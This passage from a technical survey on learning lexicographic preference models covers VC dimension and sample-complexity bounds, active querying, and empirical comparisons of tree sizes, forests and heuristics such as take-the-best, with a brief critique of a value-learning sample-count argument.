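Trees with conditional preferences are far more flexible. Booth and colleagues proved that their VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, whether or not importance is conditional. A fully branched tree has 2ⁿ − 1 nodes, and each can have its own local preference, so choosing one pair of outcomes per node gives the lower bound. No class of strict rankings can have a higher VC dimension. There are only 2ⁿ outcomes, so any 2ⁿ distinct pairs of them must include a loop. One way of ordering those pairs puts A above B, B above C,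 and so on back to A, which no strict ranking allows. By this measure, conditional trees are as flexible as the set of all rankings, although they can represent only a small share of them.

With 20 attributes, the VC dimension is 20 for lists and 1,048,575 for conditional trees. Schmitt and Martignon note that the number of examples a learner needs to get close to the best model in a class grows in proportion to this dimension. Booth and colleagues call their result for conditional trees "rather negative", but point out that decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order and that people have learned them with great success.

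Even a very short list has some flexibility, because the program can choose which attribute to use. Lists of one attribute chosen from 20 have VC dimension 5. Five comparisons have 32 possible sets of answers, and each attribute can produce two of them, because reversing its local preference reverses all its answers. Sixteen suitably varied attributes can therefore produce all 32. This means a one-attribute list that fits five comparisons perfectly may do so only by chance.

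### Counting the models

The other estimate needs only the number of models in the class, written |H|. It assumes that one of these models orders every pair as the person would, and that the program returns a model consistent with m random examples. A model is bad if it gets more than a share ε of new comparisons wrong.

1. A bad model orders one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
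2. It orders all m examples correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them is consistent with all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm).
4. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the program's model has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

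With 20 binary attributes, there are 20! × 2²⁰ lists that use all 20, and the natural logarithm of this number is 56.2. Since ln(1/0.05) is 3.0, the program needs 10 × (56.2 + 3.0), or about 592 examples, for an error of at most 10% and a 5% chance of failure. There are only 20 × 19 × 18 × 2³ = 54,720 lists of exactly three attributes, and 140 examples are enough for these.

Finding which three attributes matter, out of 1,140 possible sets, takes about 70 of the 140 examples. Learning their order and local preferences takes another 39, and reaching the confidence level takes 30. A program given the three attributes in advance would need 69 examples.

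The figures 592 and 140 both apply to a person who cares about only three attributes, because some list of all 20 also orders all of that person's strict preferences correctly. The second figure is lower because the program may return only shorter lists. If a greedy program adds two unneeded attributes and returns a list of five, the relevant figure is 209.

For trees, suppose that every path tests exactly three attributes and that each node has its own attribute and local preference. There are 20 choices of attribute for the root, 19 for each of the two nodes below it, and 18 for each of the four at the bottom. With two possible local preferences at each of the seven nodes, this makes 20 × 19² × 18⁴ × 2⁷, or about 97 billion trees, and the program needs 283 examples. Other path lengths give these numbers:

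| Attributes per path | Examples for a fixed list | Examples for a fully branched tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 104 | 140 |
| 3 | 140 | 283 |
| 4 | 175 | 566 |
| 5 | 209 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 592 | about 12.6 million |

Each extra attribute adds about 35 to the number of examples needed to learn a short list, but roughly doubles the number needed to learn a tree. Limiting path length therefore matters much more for trees.

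The total number of attributes, n, matters much less. A binary tree has at most one node on the first level, two on the second and four on the third, so a limit of k attributes per path allows at most 1 + 2 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 nodes, whatever n is. Each node has at most n possible attributes with two local preferences each, so there are at most (2n) to the power 2ᵏ − 1 fully branched trees, and ln|H| is at most (2ᵏ − 1) · ln(2n), which grows only logarithmically with n. If n rises from 20 to 1,000, the three-attribute tree needs 562 examples instead of 283, and the three-attribute list needs 258 instead of 140. A list of all the attributes, by contrast, needs 66,083 instead of 592.

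These numbers are enough for any source of comparisons, even the least helpful, so a program may need far fewer. *A Theory of Universal Learning* criticises such guarantees as too pessimistic, because real data are rarely the worst case and learning in practice can be much faster.

The figure of 592 examples for full lists is pessimistic, partly because it counts whole lists. If the examples are random pairs from the whole domain, the first six attributes of a list decide 63 out of 64 pairs, so a bad list must make nearly all its mistakes in those six places. We can therefore count only the possible first six entries, which reduces the 592 examples to 288. On such data, the limit of three attributes saves about half of the examples rather than three quarters.

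### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation assumes that some model in the class the program searches matches the person's true preferences. Suppose a flat-hunter cares about six attributes but the program may use only three. Even if it finds the three most important ones, it will rate the two flats as tied in one in nine of the random pairs where the flat-hunter strictly prefers one. If ties count as failures, the error stays above 10% no matter how many examples the program sees.

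The labels must also be correct, because a single wrong one can rule out the true list. If some labels are wrong, or no model in the class matches the true preferences, the program can instead look for the model with the fewest mistakes. For its error to be within ε of the best in the class, (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples are enough. With the same ε and δ, that is 2,920 for lists of three attributes, 5,798 for trees with three attributes per path and 11,978 for full lists. The short lists still need only about a quarter as many examples as full lists, but all three numbers are at least 20 times as high as before. Finding the model with the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard, even for fixed lists.

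Finally, the guarantee holds only if the new comparisons come from the same source as the examples, so it may not hold if the stock of flats changes. It also covers only the kinds of pair in the training data. If those are all strict preferences, ranking one flat above another that the person likes equally does not add to a list's measured error.

### Recorded choices

A sales history contains no comparisons, so it needs a different calculation. In 2022, Fargier and colleagues derived one for the tree with the lowest mean rank, measuring its error by the ranking loss described earlier. For a fixed list over n attributes with at most d values each, the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of recorded choices is at least

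(ln d + ln(n + 1) + ln(1/δ)) · (d(d + 1))² / (2ε²).

The number of attributes again appears only in a logarithm. With binary attributes and the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 12,120 choices for 20 attributes and 19,076 for 1,000. These figures are high mostly because the proof uses loose bounds. A tighter version of the same argument for binary attributes lowers the 12,120 to 1,337.

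We can't compare these figures directly with the 592 comparisons, because a ranking loss of 0.1 is a weak guarantee. In a domain of about a million outcomes, it allows the typical chosen outcome to rank 100,000 places too low. A loss of 0.01 would be more useful but requires 100 times as many choices.

For branching trees, the number of examples given in the paper also grows with the square of the number of leaves. The proof covers only combinations of attributes that share a node, although the frequencies on a branch also depend on the values above it. Accounting for those values would raise the number further, but it would still depend on n only through a logarithm.

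Fargier and colleagues' trees are complete, so this result doesn't depend on short paths. The number of choices needed grows slowly with n because the top levels of a list mostly determine an outcome's rank, and mistakes near the bottom barely affect it.

### Asking instead of watching

A program that chooses its own questions needs fewer answers. For fixed lists of n attributes, Booth and colleagues give the minimum as n + log₂(n!), which is about 82 for 20 attributes. The program first asks one question per attribute to learn the local preferences. It then compares an outcome that is better on half of the attributes with one that is better on the other half. The most important attribute is in the half where the preferred outcome is better, so repeated halving finds it among 20 attributes in five questions. The program repeats this search for each level, and the whole procedure takes at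 most 89 questions. Trees with conditional preferences need more than a million answers even if importance is unconditional, because every row of every preference table could be different.

These counts assume that every attribute matters. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, study the case in which most attributes are irrelevant, using CP-nets instead of trees. In their example, a household robot picks evening clothes for a woman named Susan. The clothes have six attributes, but she cares only about the jacket, trousers and shirt. She prefers a black jacket and black trousers, and wants a red shirt if they match and a white one if they don't.

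Susan is wearing a black jacket and black trousers when she swaps the white shirt the robot chose for a red one. The robot records that she prefers red. At the next event the black trousers are in the wash, and she swaps a red shirt for a white one. To find out what changed her mind, the robot combines some items from the first outfit with the rest from the second and asks which shirt she would prefer with them. Each answer halves the number of items that could be responsible, and two questions are enough to identify the trousers.

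The method needs at most e · ⌈log₂ n⌉ questions, where e is the number of links between attributes in the network. It also needs at most s + 1 rounds in which the person accepts the current model or corrects it, where s is the number of rules plus the number of links. Susan's network has six rules and two links, so the limits are 6 questions and 9 rounds. If her wardrobe had 1,000 attributes and she still cared about three, the limits would be 20 questions and 9 rounds.

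Koriche and Zanuttini proved that no program can learn these networks efficiently from corrections alone, without asking questions, because an unhelpful person can always choose corrections that rule out only a tiny share of the remaining networks. This is again a worst case, since Susan is presumably not trying to be unhelpful.

The method would not be enough to learn a lexicographic tree. Each of its questions compares two outcomes that differ in a single attribute. The answers reveal local preferences and the conditions on them, but they can't show which of two attributes is more important, because the comparison involves no trade-off. The program needs questions like those of Booth and colleagues to learn relative importance.

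### Are values learnable only if they are low-dimensional?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar calculation to human values. It argues that an AI system can learn them from behaviour only because evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels. The post argues that learning values with a thousand independent dimensions would take at least 20 billion demonstrations.

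The number comes from a formula by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A program watches an expert whose unknown reward is a weighted sum of k known features, and tries to earn nearly as much reward as the expert. It is enough to watch

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ sets how far ahead rewards count. With γ = 0.99, or about 100 steps, and the same ε and δ as above, ten features give 120 million demonstrations and 1,000 features give 21 billion.

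However, the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and far fewer can be enough. For a grid with 64 features, it gives about a billion, but Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's performance with only a few. In a driving simulator, the method imitated each of five driving styles after a single two-minute demonstration of that style.

The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%, but in Abbeel and Ng's set-up it is 0.1%, because the reward is at most 1 per step and the total over the whole horizon can reach 100. Allowing an error of 10% of the maximum total reduces the figure from 21 billion to 2.1 million.

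The larger problem for the argument is that a later analysis removes the steep dependence on k, the number of features. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* gives a formula in which k appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 10 features to 1,000 then takes 1.8 times as many demonstrations, instead of 177 times as many. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

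The weaker claim that having fewer relevant features helps still holds. Abbeel and Ng's program needed fewer demonstrations when they specified which features carried any reward, just as a program given the three relevant attributes needs 69 examples instead of 140.

The post proposes testing whether values have about ten dimensions by checking whether predictions from pairwise comparisons improve quickly up to about 150 comparisons and slowly after that. But a lexicographic list would produce diminishing returns even if all its attributes mattered. With 20 binary attributes, a program that had learned only the top five would correctly predict the preference in nearly all random pairs. To detect the other fifteen, the test would need pairs that tie on the top five.

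A commenter on the post also objects that even if a language model represents goodness along a single internal direction, it may do the same for elephants, and nobody could explain an elephant to an alien by sending one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. Similarly, a preference tree could have "honest" as a single attribute at its root. The counts above would treat it like "has a balcony", although deciding whether an answer is honest may take a very large model.

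### When the measurements are noisy

So far the options' attributes have been known and the person's priorities unknown. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case. The order of importance is known, but each measurement of an option gives only a noisy score on each of M objectives. The task is to find the best option with as few measurements as possible. The paper compares a lexicographic goal with a Pareto goal, which is to find every option for which no other option is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others.

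Suppose option 1 is better on the first half of M objectives and option 2 is better on the second half, by the same amount on every objective. Under the Pareto goal both options are in the answer, while under the lexicographic goal only option 1 is. When the required certainty is high, the lexicographic goal needs about M/2 times as many measurements as the Pareto goal, or about ten times as many with 20 objectives. The lexicographic answer depends entirely on the first objective, so a small error there could reverse it. With 20 objectives, errors would have to cancel an option's advantage on ten objectives at once to remove it from the Pareto answer.

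Now suppose that option 1 is better by 1 on every objective except the last, where it is better by only 0.1. Option 1 is the best choice under both goals, but the Pareto goal requires 100 times as many measurements because, unlike the lexicographic goal, it depends on the sign of the last difference.

A lexicographic rule therefore doesn't always take less effort to apply than one that considers every attribute. It takes little effort when the options clearly differ on the most important attribute, but much more when they nearly tie on it. Xue and colleagues take the order of importance as given, so their result doesn't show how many comparisons a program needs to learn that order.

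They also consider measuring one objective at a time. If one option is better by the same amount on all M objectives, the lexicographic goal needs no more measurements than before, since it uses only the first objective. The Pareto goal needs M times as many.

An exact tie on the first objective is the worst case for the lexicographic goal. No number of noisy measurements can establish that two continuous scores are equal, so the program could never safely move on to the second objective. Price bands avoid this as long as each flat's band is known.

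## Do smaller trees predict better?

The counts in the previous section are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show how small and large trees compare on ordinary data. In 2016, Liu and Truszczynski compared five kinds of partial tree on twelve data sets.

### Twelve rankings made from class labels

Each example is a pair of items with different labels from the labelled collections described earlier. Edible mushrooms rank above poisonous ones, benign tumours above malignant ones, and good credit risks above bad ones. The labels for wines and vehicle silhouettes have no natural order, so Liu and Truszczynski chose one arbitrarily. These rankings aren't anyone's actual preferences, but they still show how well each kind of tree can learn a ranking.

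Each data set has five to ten attributes with at most four values each. The smallest has 792 strict examples and the largest 682,721. The greedy program learned from a random 70% of the examples, and the other 30% served as the test. These are the averages over the twelve data sets, with size measured in preference table entries:

| Kind of tree | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list (UIUP) | 85.3% | 7.6 |
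| Single path, each table depending on at most one other attribute (UICP) | 86.2% | 21.6 |
| CIUP, filled in level by level | 86.3% | 31.0 |
| CIUP, filled in path by path | 86.2% | 72.9 |
| CICP | 87.2% | 69.5 |

The most flexible class, CICP, has the highest accuracy on seven data sets, ties for the highest on four, and falls short only on the mushroom data set. This counts against any simple rule that smaller trees predict better. But CICP trees are less than two percentage points more accurate than fixed lists, and they are nine times as large.

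A large tree also doesn't necessarily have useful branches. On the car data, replacing a fixed list with a CICP tree increases the size from 6 entries to about 110 and the accuracy by 0.2 points. On the mushroom data, it increases the size from about 8 entries to 16 and the accuracy by 5 points. CICP trees beat the lists by an average of 2.6 points on the six data sets where the trees have fewer than 31 entries, and by 1.1 points on the other six, where they have more than 80.

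The strongest apparent evidence for leaving attributes out comes from the wine data, where the lists use an average of only 5.1 of the ten attributes and get 95.5% of the test pairs right. Nobody compared these lists with longer ones, so the result doesn't show whether leaving attributes out improved accuracy. The program stopped adding attributes because it had no undecided examples left. If wines with different labels differ in many attributes, a few attributes are enough to decide every pair, which makes the list short and may also make the task easy. The car data contain every possible combination of values, so some pairs differ in only one attribute, and the lists use all six.

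The summary in the paper is tidier than its results:

- It states that CICP trees are the most accurate on all twelve data sets. On the mushrooms, CIUP trees filled in level by level do better, with 77.1% against 76.6%.
- It reports a clear gain for lists from more training data on every data set. On the wines, lists get 95.5% right whether they learn from 250 examples or 7,225.
- It recommends the CIUP trees filled in level by level, because they are small and fall more than two points behind CICP trees only on the German credit data. The gap there is 1.4 points. It is larger than two on the radar data (3.2 points) and the mammography data (2.7).

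The recommended trees are less than half the size of CICP trees but 0.9 points less accurate on average, so they are still a reasonable choice for someone who wants a readable model.

### Flexibility or better search?

All the trees in the table come from a greedy program, which may miss the best tree in its class. Liu and Truszczynski also used an exact search to find the best fixed list for 250 examples. The exact lists averaged 85.5% on new pairs and the greedy lists 83.2%. Most of that difference comes from two data sets. On the mushroom data, the exact lists scored 84.8% and the greedy lists 70.3%.

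More data did not make up for the weaker search. With 5,913 mushroom examples, the greedy lists reached 71.6% and the greedy CICP trees 76.6%. A well-chosen fixed list learned from 250 examples beat the most flexible trees by eight points. The greedy lists did badly because of how the program chose them, but anyone comparing only greedy trees would have blamed the simplicity of lists.

According to the paper, exact models can overfit and predict less accurately than greedy ones. But with single lists and 250 examples, the exact lists were at least as accurate as the greedy ones on all twelve data sets.

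### A test that favours large trees

Extra attributes may lead a tree to rank one item above another when both have the same label, such as two equally acceptable cars. The scoring doesn't penalize this because the test contains no such pairs. Ties also count as failures, so adding an attribute to the end of a path can raise the score but never lower it.

The data split also favours large trees. The radar data have 118 items, 56 with one label and 62 with the other, which make 56 × 62 = 3,472 strict pairs. Each item appears in at least 56 of them. With 70% of the pairs used for training, every item almost certainly appears in the training set. The test therefore measures accuracy on new pairs of items that were already in training, and a model can do well by memorising which items are good.

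This may explain some results for decision trees, which classify a pair by applying a series of tests to both items. In 2016, Liu and Truszczynski found them more accurate than partial lexicographic trees, but rarely by more than three percentage points. In their later work on forests, they report accuracies of about 99% for decision trees and 87% for single lexicographic trees, and attribute the difference to the large size of the decision trees. Eight of the twelve data sets have only two labels, so a model that has memorized the label of one item in a strict pair can predict which item wins.

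Bräuning and Hüllermeier ran a harder test by splitting the items instead of the pairs. In each of ten rounds, they held back a tenth of the items and learned from the rest. They compared four models on ten data sets with two labels, using the C-index, which gives half a point for a tie:

| Model | Average C-index |
|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, which adds up evidence from every attribute | 0.867 |
| Branching lexicographic tree with up to two attributes per node | 0.841 |
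| Decision tree | 0.789 |
| Fixed lexicographic list | 0.759 |

Decision trees no longer come close to 99%. On heart-scan data they score 0.511, barely better than chance. The two studies also use different measures and prepare the data differently, so the split may not fully explain the difference in scores.

Branching trees still predict better than fixed lists on average, even with unfamiliar items. The lists do better on four of the ten data sets, but never by more than 0.02. The trees do better on the other six, by as much as 0.345 on the radar data. Too little flexibility hurt predictions far more here than too much. Yet naive Bayes, which has no branches and uses every attribute, beats the branching trees on seven data sets.

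Bräuning and Hüllermeier's trees left almost no pairs undecided. Their experiment compares flexible models with rigid ones and doesn't show whether short paths do better than long ones.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain such results by splitting a model's expected error into parts. Imagine that a program learns from many different samples of the same person's choices. *Bias* is the gap between its average prediction and the truth. *Variance* measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. For numerical predictions and squared error,

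expected error = bias² + variance + noise,

where noise is the part that no model could predict. A rigid model tends to have a high bias because it can't represent some patterns, and a flexible one tends to have a high variance because it also fits accidents of the sample. Errors in choosing between two options don't add up in this exact way, but the same trade-off applies.

Suppose a computer shopper makes ten choices between yellow and black, five among laptops and five among desktops. In each choice there is a 70% chance that the shopper picks the colour they really prefer. The program adopts whichever colour won more often. It can use one colour preference for all computers, or a separate one for each type. Its expected accuracy on new choices is as follows:

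| Shopper's real preference | One rule for both types | A rule for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Same colour for both types | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| Opposite colours | 50.0% | 63.5% |

The best possible accuracy is 70%. If the preferences are the same, separate rules are 2.5 points less accurate than a single rule, because each is learned from only five choices. If the preferences are opposite, a single rule does no better than guessing, however many choices it is learned from. With 100 choices instead of ten, separate rules come within about a tenth of a point of 70% in either case.

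There is therefore less reason to avoid conditions when data is plentiful. Liu and Truszczynski used a greedy method to train trees on between 554 and 477,904 examples, and CICP trees did best. The result may be different when the only data is one person's answers to twenty questions.

### Pruning on artificial and real data

Fargier and colleagues tested whether removing conditions helps when a program learns from recorded choices. They generated 750 hidden trees with ten attributes of two to six values each, in which each node above the leaves had a 20% chance of branching. They drew choices from each tree's ranking, with higher-ranked outcomes more likely, and used them to learn a fixed list, an unpruned tree and a pruned tree.

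The pruned trees had a lower ranking loss than the unpruned ones at every sample size, and were much smaller. This fits the colour example. The unpruned program branches wherever it has enough choices, even if the preferences on the branches don't differ. In these hidden trees the preferences usually didn't differ, so many of the branches only divided the data. The fixed lists improved at first and then levelled off, because a list can't represent the conditions that did exist, however much data there is.

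On the 27,088 Renault sales, pruning did not seem to help. Fargier and colleagues tested those trees by replaying the configuration of each car in a held-out tenth of the sales. The program recommended a value for one attribute at a time, in random order, and then received the buyer's choice. Its recommendations matched that choice 78.2% of the time with a single tree and one attribute per node, and 88.0% of the time with three clusters of similar cars and up to three attributes per node.

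The result probably differs because options on a real car depend on each other, so more of the conditions were worth keeping. The number of clusters shows the same trade-off as the number of branches. Accuracy was highest with three or four clusters and fell with five, when each tree had fewer sales to learn from.

### Many small trees

Another way to reduce variance is to average over many models, since errors that differ between them partly cancel out. Yaman and colleagues tested this on randomly generated lists of 15 attributes, all relevant, giving each program only 2 to 20 observed choices. Both of their voting methods predicted better on average than the greedy program's single list at every number of choices. After two choices, the worst greedy list was right about 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

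They also tried giving the program a ranking of groups of attributes by importance. Nine attributes can form 986,410 ordered lists of any length. (The paper prints 905,970, but its formula gives 986,410.) If the attributes are split into three ranked groups of three, only 646 of these lists remain. In a test with ten attributes, this kind of information improved variable voting significantly at every sample size except the largest, 20 choices.

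Knowing something about the attributes' order of importance improved prediction when data were scarce, because it left fewer candidate models. This information was correct by construction and did not remove any attributes.

The forests of Liu and Truszczynski, with 5,000 trees learned from 50 examples each, apply voting to larger data sets:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single greedy list | 85.3% |
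| Single greedy CICP tree | 87.2% |
| Forest of greedy lists | 87.0% |
| Forest of greedy CICP trees | 89.3% |
| Forest of exact lists | 89.5% |

Forests of exact lists beat single CICP trees on ten of the twelve data sets. On the mushrooms, they score 90.2%, compared with 76.6% for the single trees. They also match forests of greedy CICP trees, even though a fixed list can't express any condition. The paper states that forests of exact lists beat forests of greedy lists on every data set except the cars, but the exact lists are also slightly worse on the vehicles.

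In 2018, Liu and Truszczynski found that forests predicted best when each tree learned from 50 examples rather than 100 or 200, which also made the trees smaller. Smaller trees therefore predicted better here, but only as members of a forest. Trees that learn from small samples probably differ more from one another, so more of their errors cancel out. Liu and Truszczynski (2019) also report in *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* that the voting rule makes little difference to the combined ranking.

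Someone who replaces one tree with 5,000 gains about two to four points of accuracy and gives up the short, readable model.

### Predicting people's choices

Class labels have no reason to follow a lexicographic order, but people may actually decide that way. Bräuning, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Lexicographic preferences for predictive modeling of human decision making*, argue that such orders plausibly describe how people think, and apply a generalised version to decisions in accounting. The model may still predict poorly, so it should be compared with a weighted sum.

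Kohli and Jedidi made this comparison with 69 business students, who each rated 16 imaginary laptops with five attributes. A statistical test assigned 46 of them to some kind of lexicographic rule. For these students, Kohli and Jedidi left out one laptop at a time, fitted each model to the other 15, and predicted how the missing laptop would compare with them. They scored the predictions by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The lexicographic rules averaged 0.78 and the weighted sums 0.77, so both got about 89% of the pairs right.

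The simpler models did fairly well, but the comparison is biased towards them. It leaves out the 23 students whose ratings a weighted sum clearly fit better. The test that assigned each student a rule also used all 16 ratings, including those later used to check the rule's predictions.

The test assigned 28 students to the most common lexicographic rule, which treats some values of an attribute as equal. Of these, 22 did not distinguish Dell from Compaq, and 17 did not distinguish 64 from 96 megabytes of memory. Over all 69 students, allowing such ties raised the average tau on the original ratings from 0.75 to 0.84. Part of that gain is automatic, because the version with ties includes the strict version as a special case. Still, many of the students seem to have used an attribute while ignoring differences within it, which a program that can only keep or drop whole attributes would miss.

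*Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* (2009) used the same kind of learning algorithm and found that weighted sums predicted held-out choices better overall. Lexicographic rules were better for a considerable minority of participants, and they predicted rankings better than ratings. The right model therefore seems to depend on the person and the question format.

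### Take-the-best

Psychologists have made the best-known case that ignoring information can improve prediction. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) compared methods for answering questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. They used 20 data sets with 7.7 attributes on average, fitted each method to half of the data, and tested it on the other half.

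The main heuristic, take-the-best, is a fixed list of attributes ordered by validity, which is the share of correct answers among the pairs that an attribute decides. The minimalist heuristic differs only in checking the attributes in random order. Tallying counts the attributes in favour of each option, with equal weights, while regression calculates a weight for each attribute.

| Method | Attributes checked per comparison | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
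|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the original data best, but its accuracy falls nine points on new data, while take-the-best's falls only four. The number of attributes checked does not explain the ranking on new data, because the minimalist heuristic checks the fewest and does worst, while tallying checks all of them and beats regression.

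Take-the-best also keeps every attribute in its model. It checks only 2.4 per comparison on average because, like every lexicographic list, it stops at the first attribute on which the two options differ.

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the result by bias and variance. Take-the-best scores each attribute separately and ignores correlations between them. This can put the attributes in the wrong order, which adds bias, but the scores vary less from sample to sample. A greedy program like those described earlier rescores the attributes on the examples that remain undecided. This fits the training data more closely, but Gigerenzer and Brighton found that it tends to predict less accurately from small samples. Two lists of the same length can therefore differ in accuracy because one program used finer patterns in the data to order the attributes.

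### Giving an attribute less weight

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*, dispute that tallying and take-the-best work because they ignore information. They built families of models with one adjustable setting, the strength of a prior assumption about the weights. The model is ordinary regression with no such assumption, and turns into tallying or take-the-best as the assumption becomes infinitely strong. Models between these extremes predicted best in all their simulations. They conclude that giving uncertain information less weight is better than discarding it.

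A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an attribute's true weight is b, and the program's estimate is correct on average but has variance v. The program multiplies the estimate by a number s between 0 and 1 before using it. The expected squared error of the resulting weight is

(1 − s)²b² + s²v,

where the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Let b = 1 and v = 2. Using the estimate in full (s = 1) gives an error of 2. Ignoring the attribute (s = 0) gives an error of 1, so ignoring it beats using it in full. But s = 1/3 gives an error of 0.67, which is better than both.

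The best value of s is b²/(b² + v), which is zero only if the attribute's true weight is zero. Deleting an attribute is therefore best when it is irrelevant, but too drastic when it matters a little. Because b is unknown in practice, the program must choose s with validation data and will not always find the best value.

The argument is about accuracy and assumes unlimited computation. A person with little time, or a shop that has to pay to record each attribute, may still prefer the shorter rule.

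### Changing only the path length

None of the experiments above varies path length while keeping the data, the search method and the class of tree the same. But we can calculate how much path length could matter for a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes, tested on random pairs from the whole domain.

If we cut the list after its first k attributes, 1/2ᵏ of the pairs tie, and each tie earns half credit on the C-index. The cut can raise the score by at most half of 1/2ᵏ, which happens if the deleted attributes had ordered all of these pairs wrongly. The maximum gain is 6.3 percentage points for k = 3 and 1.6 for k = 5.

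The expected effect is smaller and usually goes the other way. Suppose the last attribute on the list points to the preferred outcome in a share p of the pairs it decides, if the program has its values in the right order, and that the program gets this order right with probability q. The expected score on those pairs is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

If the attribute is irrelevant, p is ½ and the score is ½, the same as for a tie. If the attribute is even slightly informative, and the program does better than chance at learning the order of its values, the score is above ½. For example, the score is 0.54 when p = 0.6 and q = 0.7.

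On new strict comparisons from the same source, an attribute at the bottom of a list does not lower accuracy on average. A list can't give attributes fractional weights, but moving a doubtful attribute to the bottom has a similar effect and is usually safer than deleting it. An unneeded attribute lowers expected accuracy on such comparisons only if it ranks above a more useful one, or if the tree branches on it, leaving fewer examples for each branch.

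## Why can an irrelevant attribute mislead a model on new cases?

The damage from irrelevant attributes near the top of a list depends on how many rank above the relevant one and how often they vary in the new cases.

### The effect of position

A shopper looking for an electric heater cares only about safety. All the training examples come from a shop that stocks a single brand, so every heater has a blue logo, a white cable and a square base. These three attributes never differ between two heaters, so a list that ranks all three above safety is still consistent with the data. Holding back some examples for testing does not expose the problem, because those heaters come from the same shop.

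A complete LP-tree has to include the logo somewhere, even though the examples contain no information about where. The lists that Moussa and Liu use can leave it out.

Now the shopper visits an online marketplace, where all four attributes vary independently and both values of each are equally common. The shopper has a true preference only when one heater is safe and the other is not. If the list checks logo, cable and base before safety, such pairs turn out as follows:

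1. The logos differ in half of the pairs. Logo colour has nothing to do with safety here, so it picks the wrong heater half of the time. This makes 25% of the pairs wrong.
2. In half of the remaining pairs the cables differ, and again half of the answers are wrong. This adds 12.5%.
3. The base adds another 6.25% in the same way.
4. In the last 12.5% of pairs all three attributes match, and safety decides correctly.

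The total error is 43.75%. With k irrelevant attributes above the relevant one, at least one of them differs in a share 1 − 2⁻ᵏ of the pairs, so the error is (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)/2:

| Irrelevant attributes above the relevant one | Truly ranked pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 43.75% |
| 5 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 49.95% |

The error is the same whether the list prefers blue logos or red ones. It is zero if the irrelevant attributes rank below safety or are not on the list.

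Dropping the three extra attributes also prevents false preferences. The shopper likes two equally safe heaters equally, but a list that includes those attributes ranks one heater above the other in 87.5% of such pairs, wherever the attributes appear in the list.

Some learning programs automatically avoid putting an irrelevant attribute in a bad position. A program that picks the attribute that gets the most examples right puts safety at the root and then stops, because no examples remain. A program that only avoids mistakes on the examples can just as easily put the logo first. If it orders n attributes at random and only one matters, its average error is ½ − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/n, which is 27% for four attributes and 45% for twenty.

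Voting reduces the damage. In Yaman and colleagues' variable voting, all four heater attributes stay at the top level because none has ever voted against a chosen heater. The vote is right on 66% of the marketplace pairs, tied on 23% and wrong on 11%.

The formula assumes that the irrelevant attributes vary freely. If only 5% of the heaters have a red logo, two random heaters have different logos in 9.5% of pairs, and a list that compares logos first gets 4.75% of pairs wrong. But if every blue-logo heater is unsafe and every red-logo heater is safe, a list that compares logos first and prefers blue gets every pair wrong in which one heater is truly better.

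### When two attributes always agree

Suppose instead that the shop stocks two brands. One makes safe heaters with a blue logo, and the other makes unsafe heaters with a red logo. The shopper always picks the safe one. A list with only safety orders every example correctly, and so does a list with only the logo. Each has one attribute, one node and one table entry, so we can't choose between them by size, or by collecting more examples from the same shop.

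The two lists behave very differently in the marketplace, where logo and safety are independent. On the pairs with a true preference, the possible lists score as follows:

| List | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Logo only | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Safety, then logo | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Logo, then safety | 75% | 0% | 25% |

A program that keeps one attribute at random is right in 62.5% of these pairs on average and wrong in 12.5%. A program that keeps both in random order is wrong just as often but right in 87.5%, so requiring the shorter list turns correct answers into ties without reducing errors.

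The smallest tree that fits the examples can even be the wrong one. Suppose the data record safety as three separate test results. Safe heaters pass all three tests, and each unsafe heater fails one, but not always the same one. A tree that uses the tests therefore needs all three attributes, while a tree that uses the logo still needs only one. A search for the smallest consistent tree returns the one that uses the logo.

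The program needs something other than size to decide between safety and the logo. One option is a comparison in which the two attributes predict different choices, such as a safe heater with a red logo against an unsafe one with a blue logo. A single correct answer to such a comparison is enough, but waiting for one to turn up by chance takes longer. If 1% of the shopper's comparisons distinguish safety from the logo, the program needs 299 comparisons for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does.

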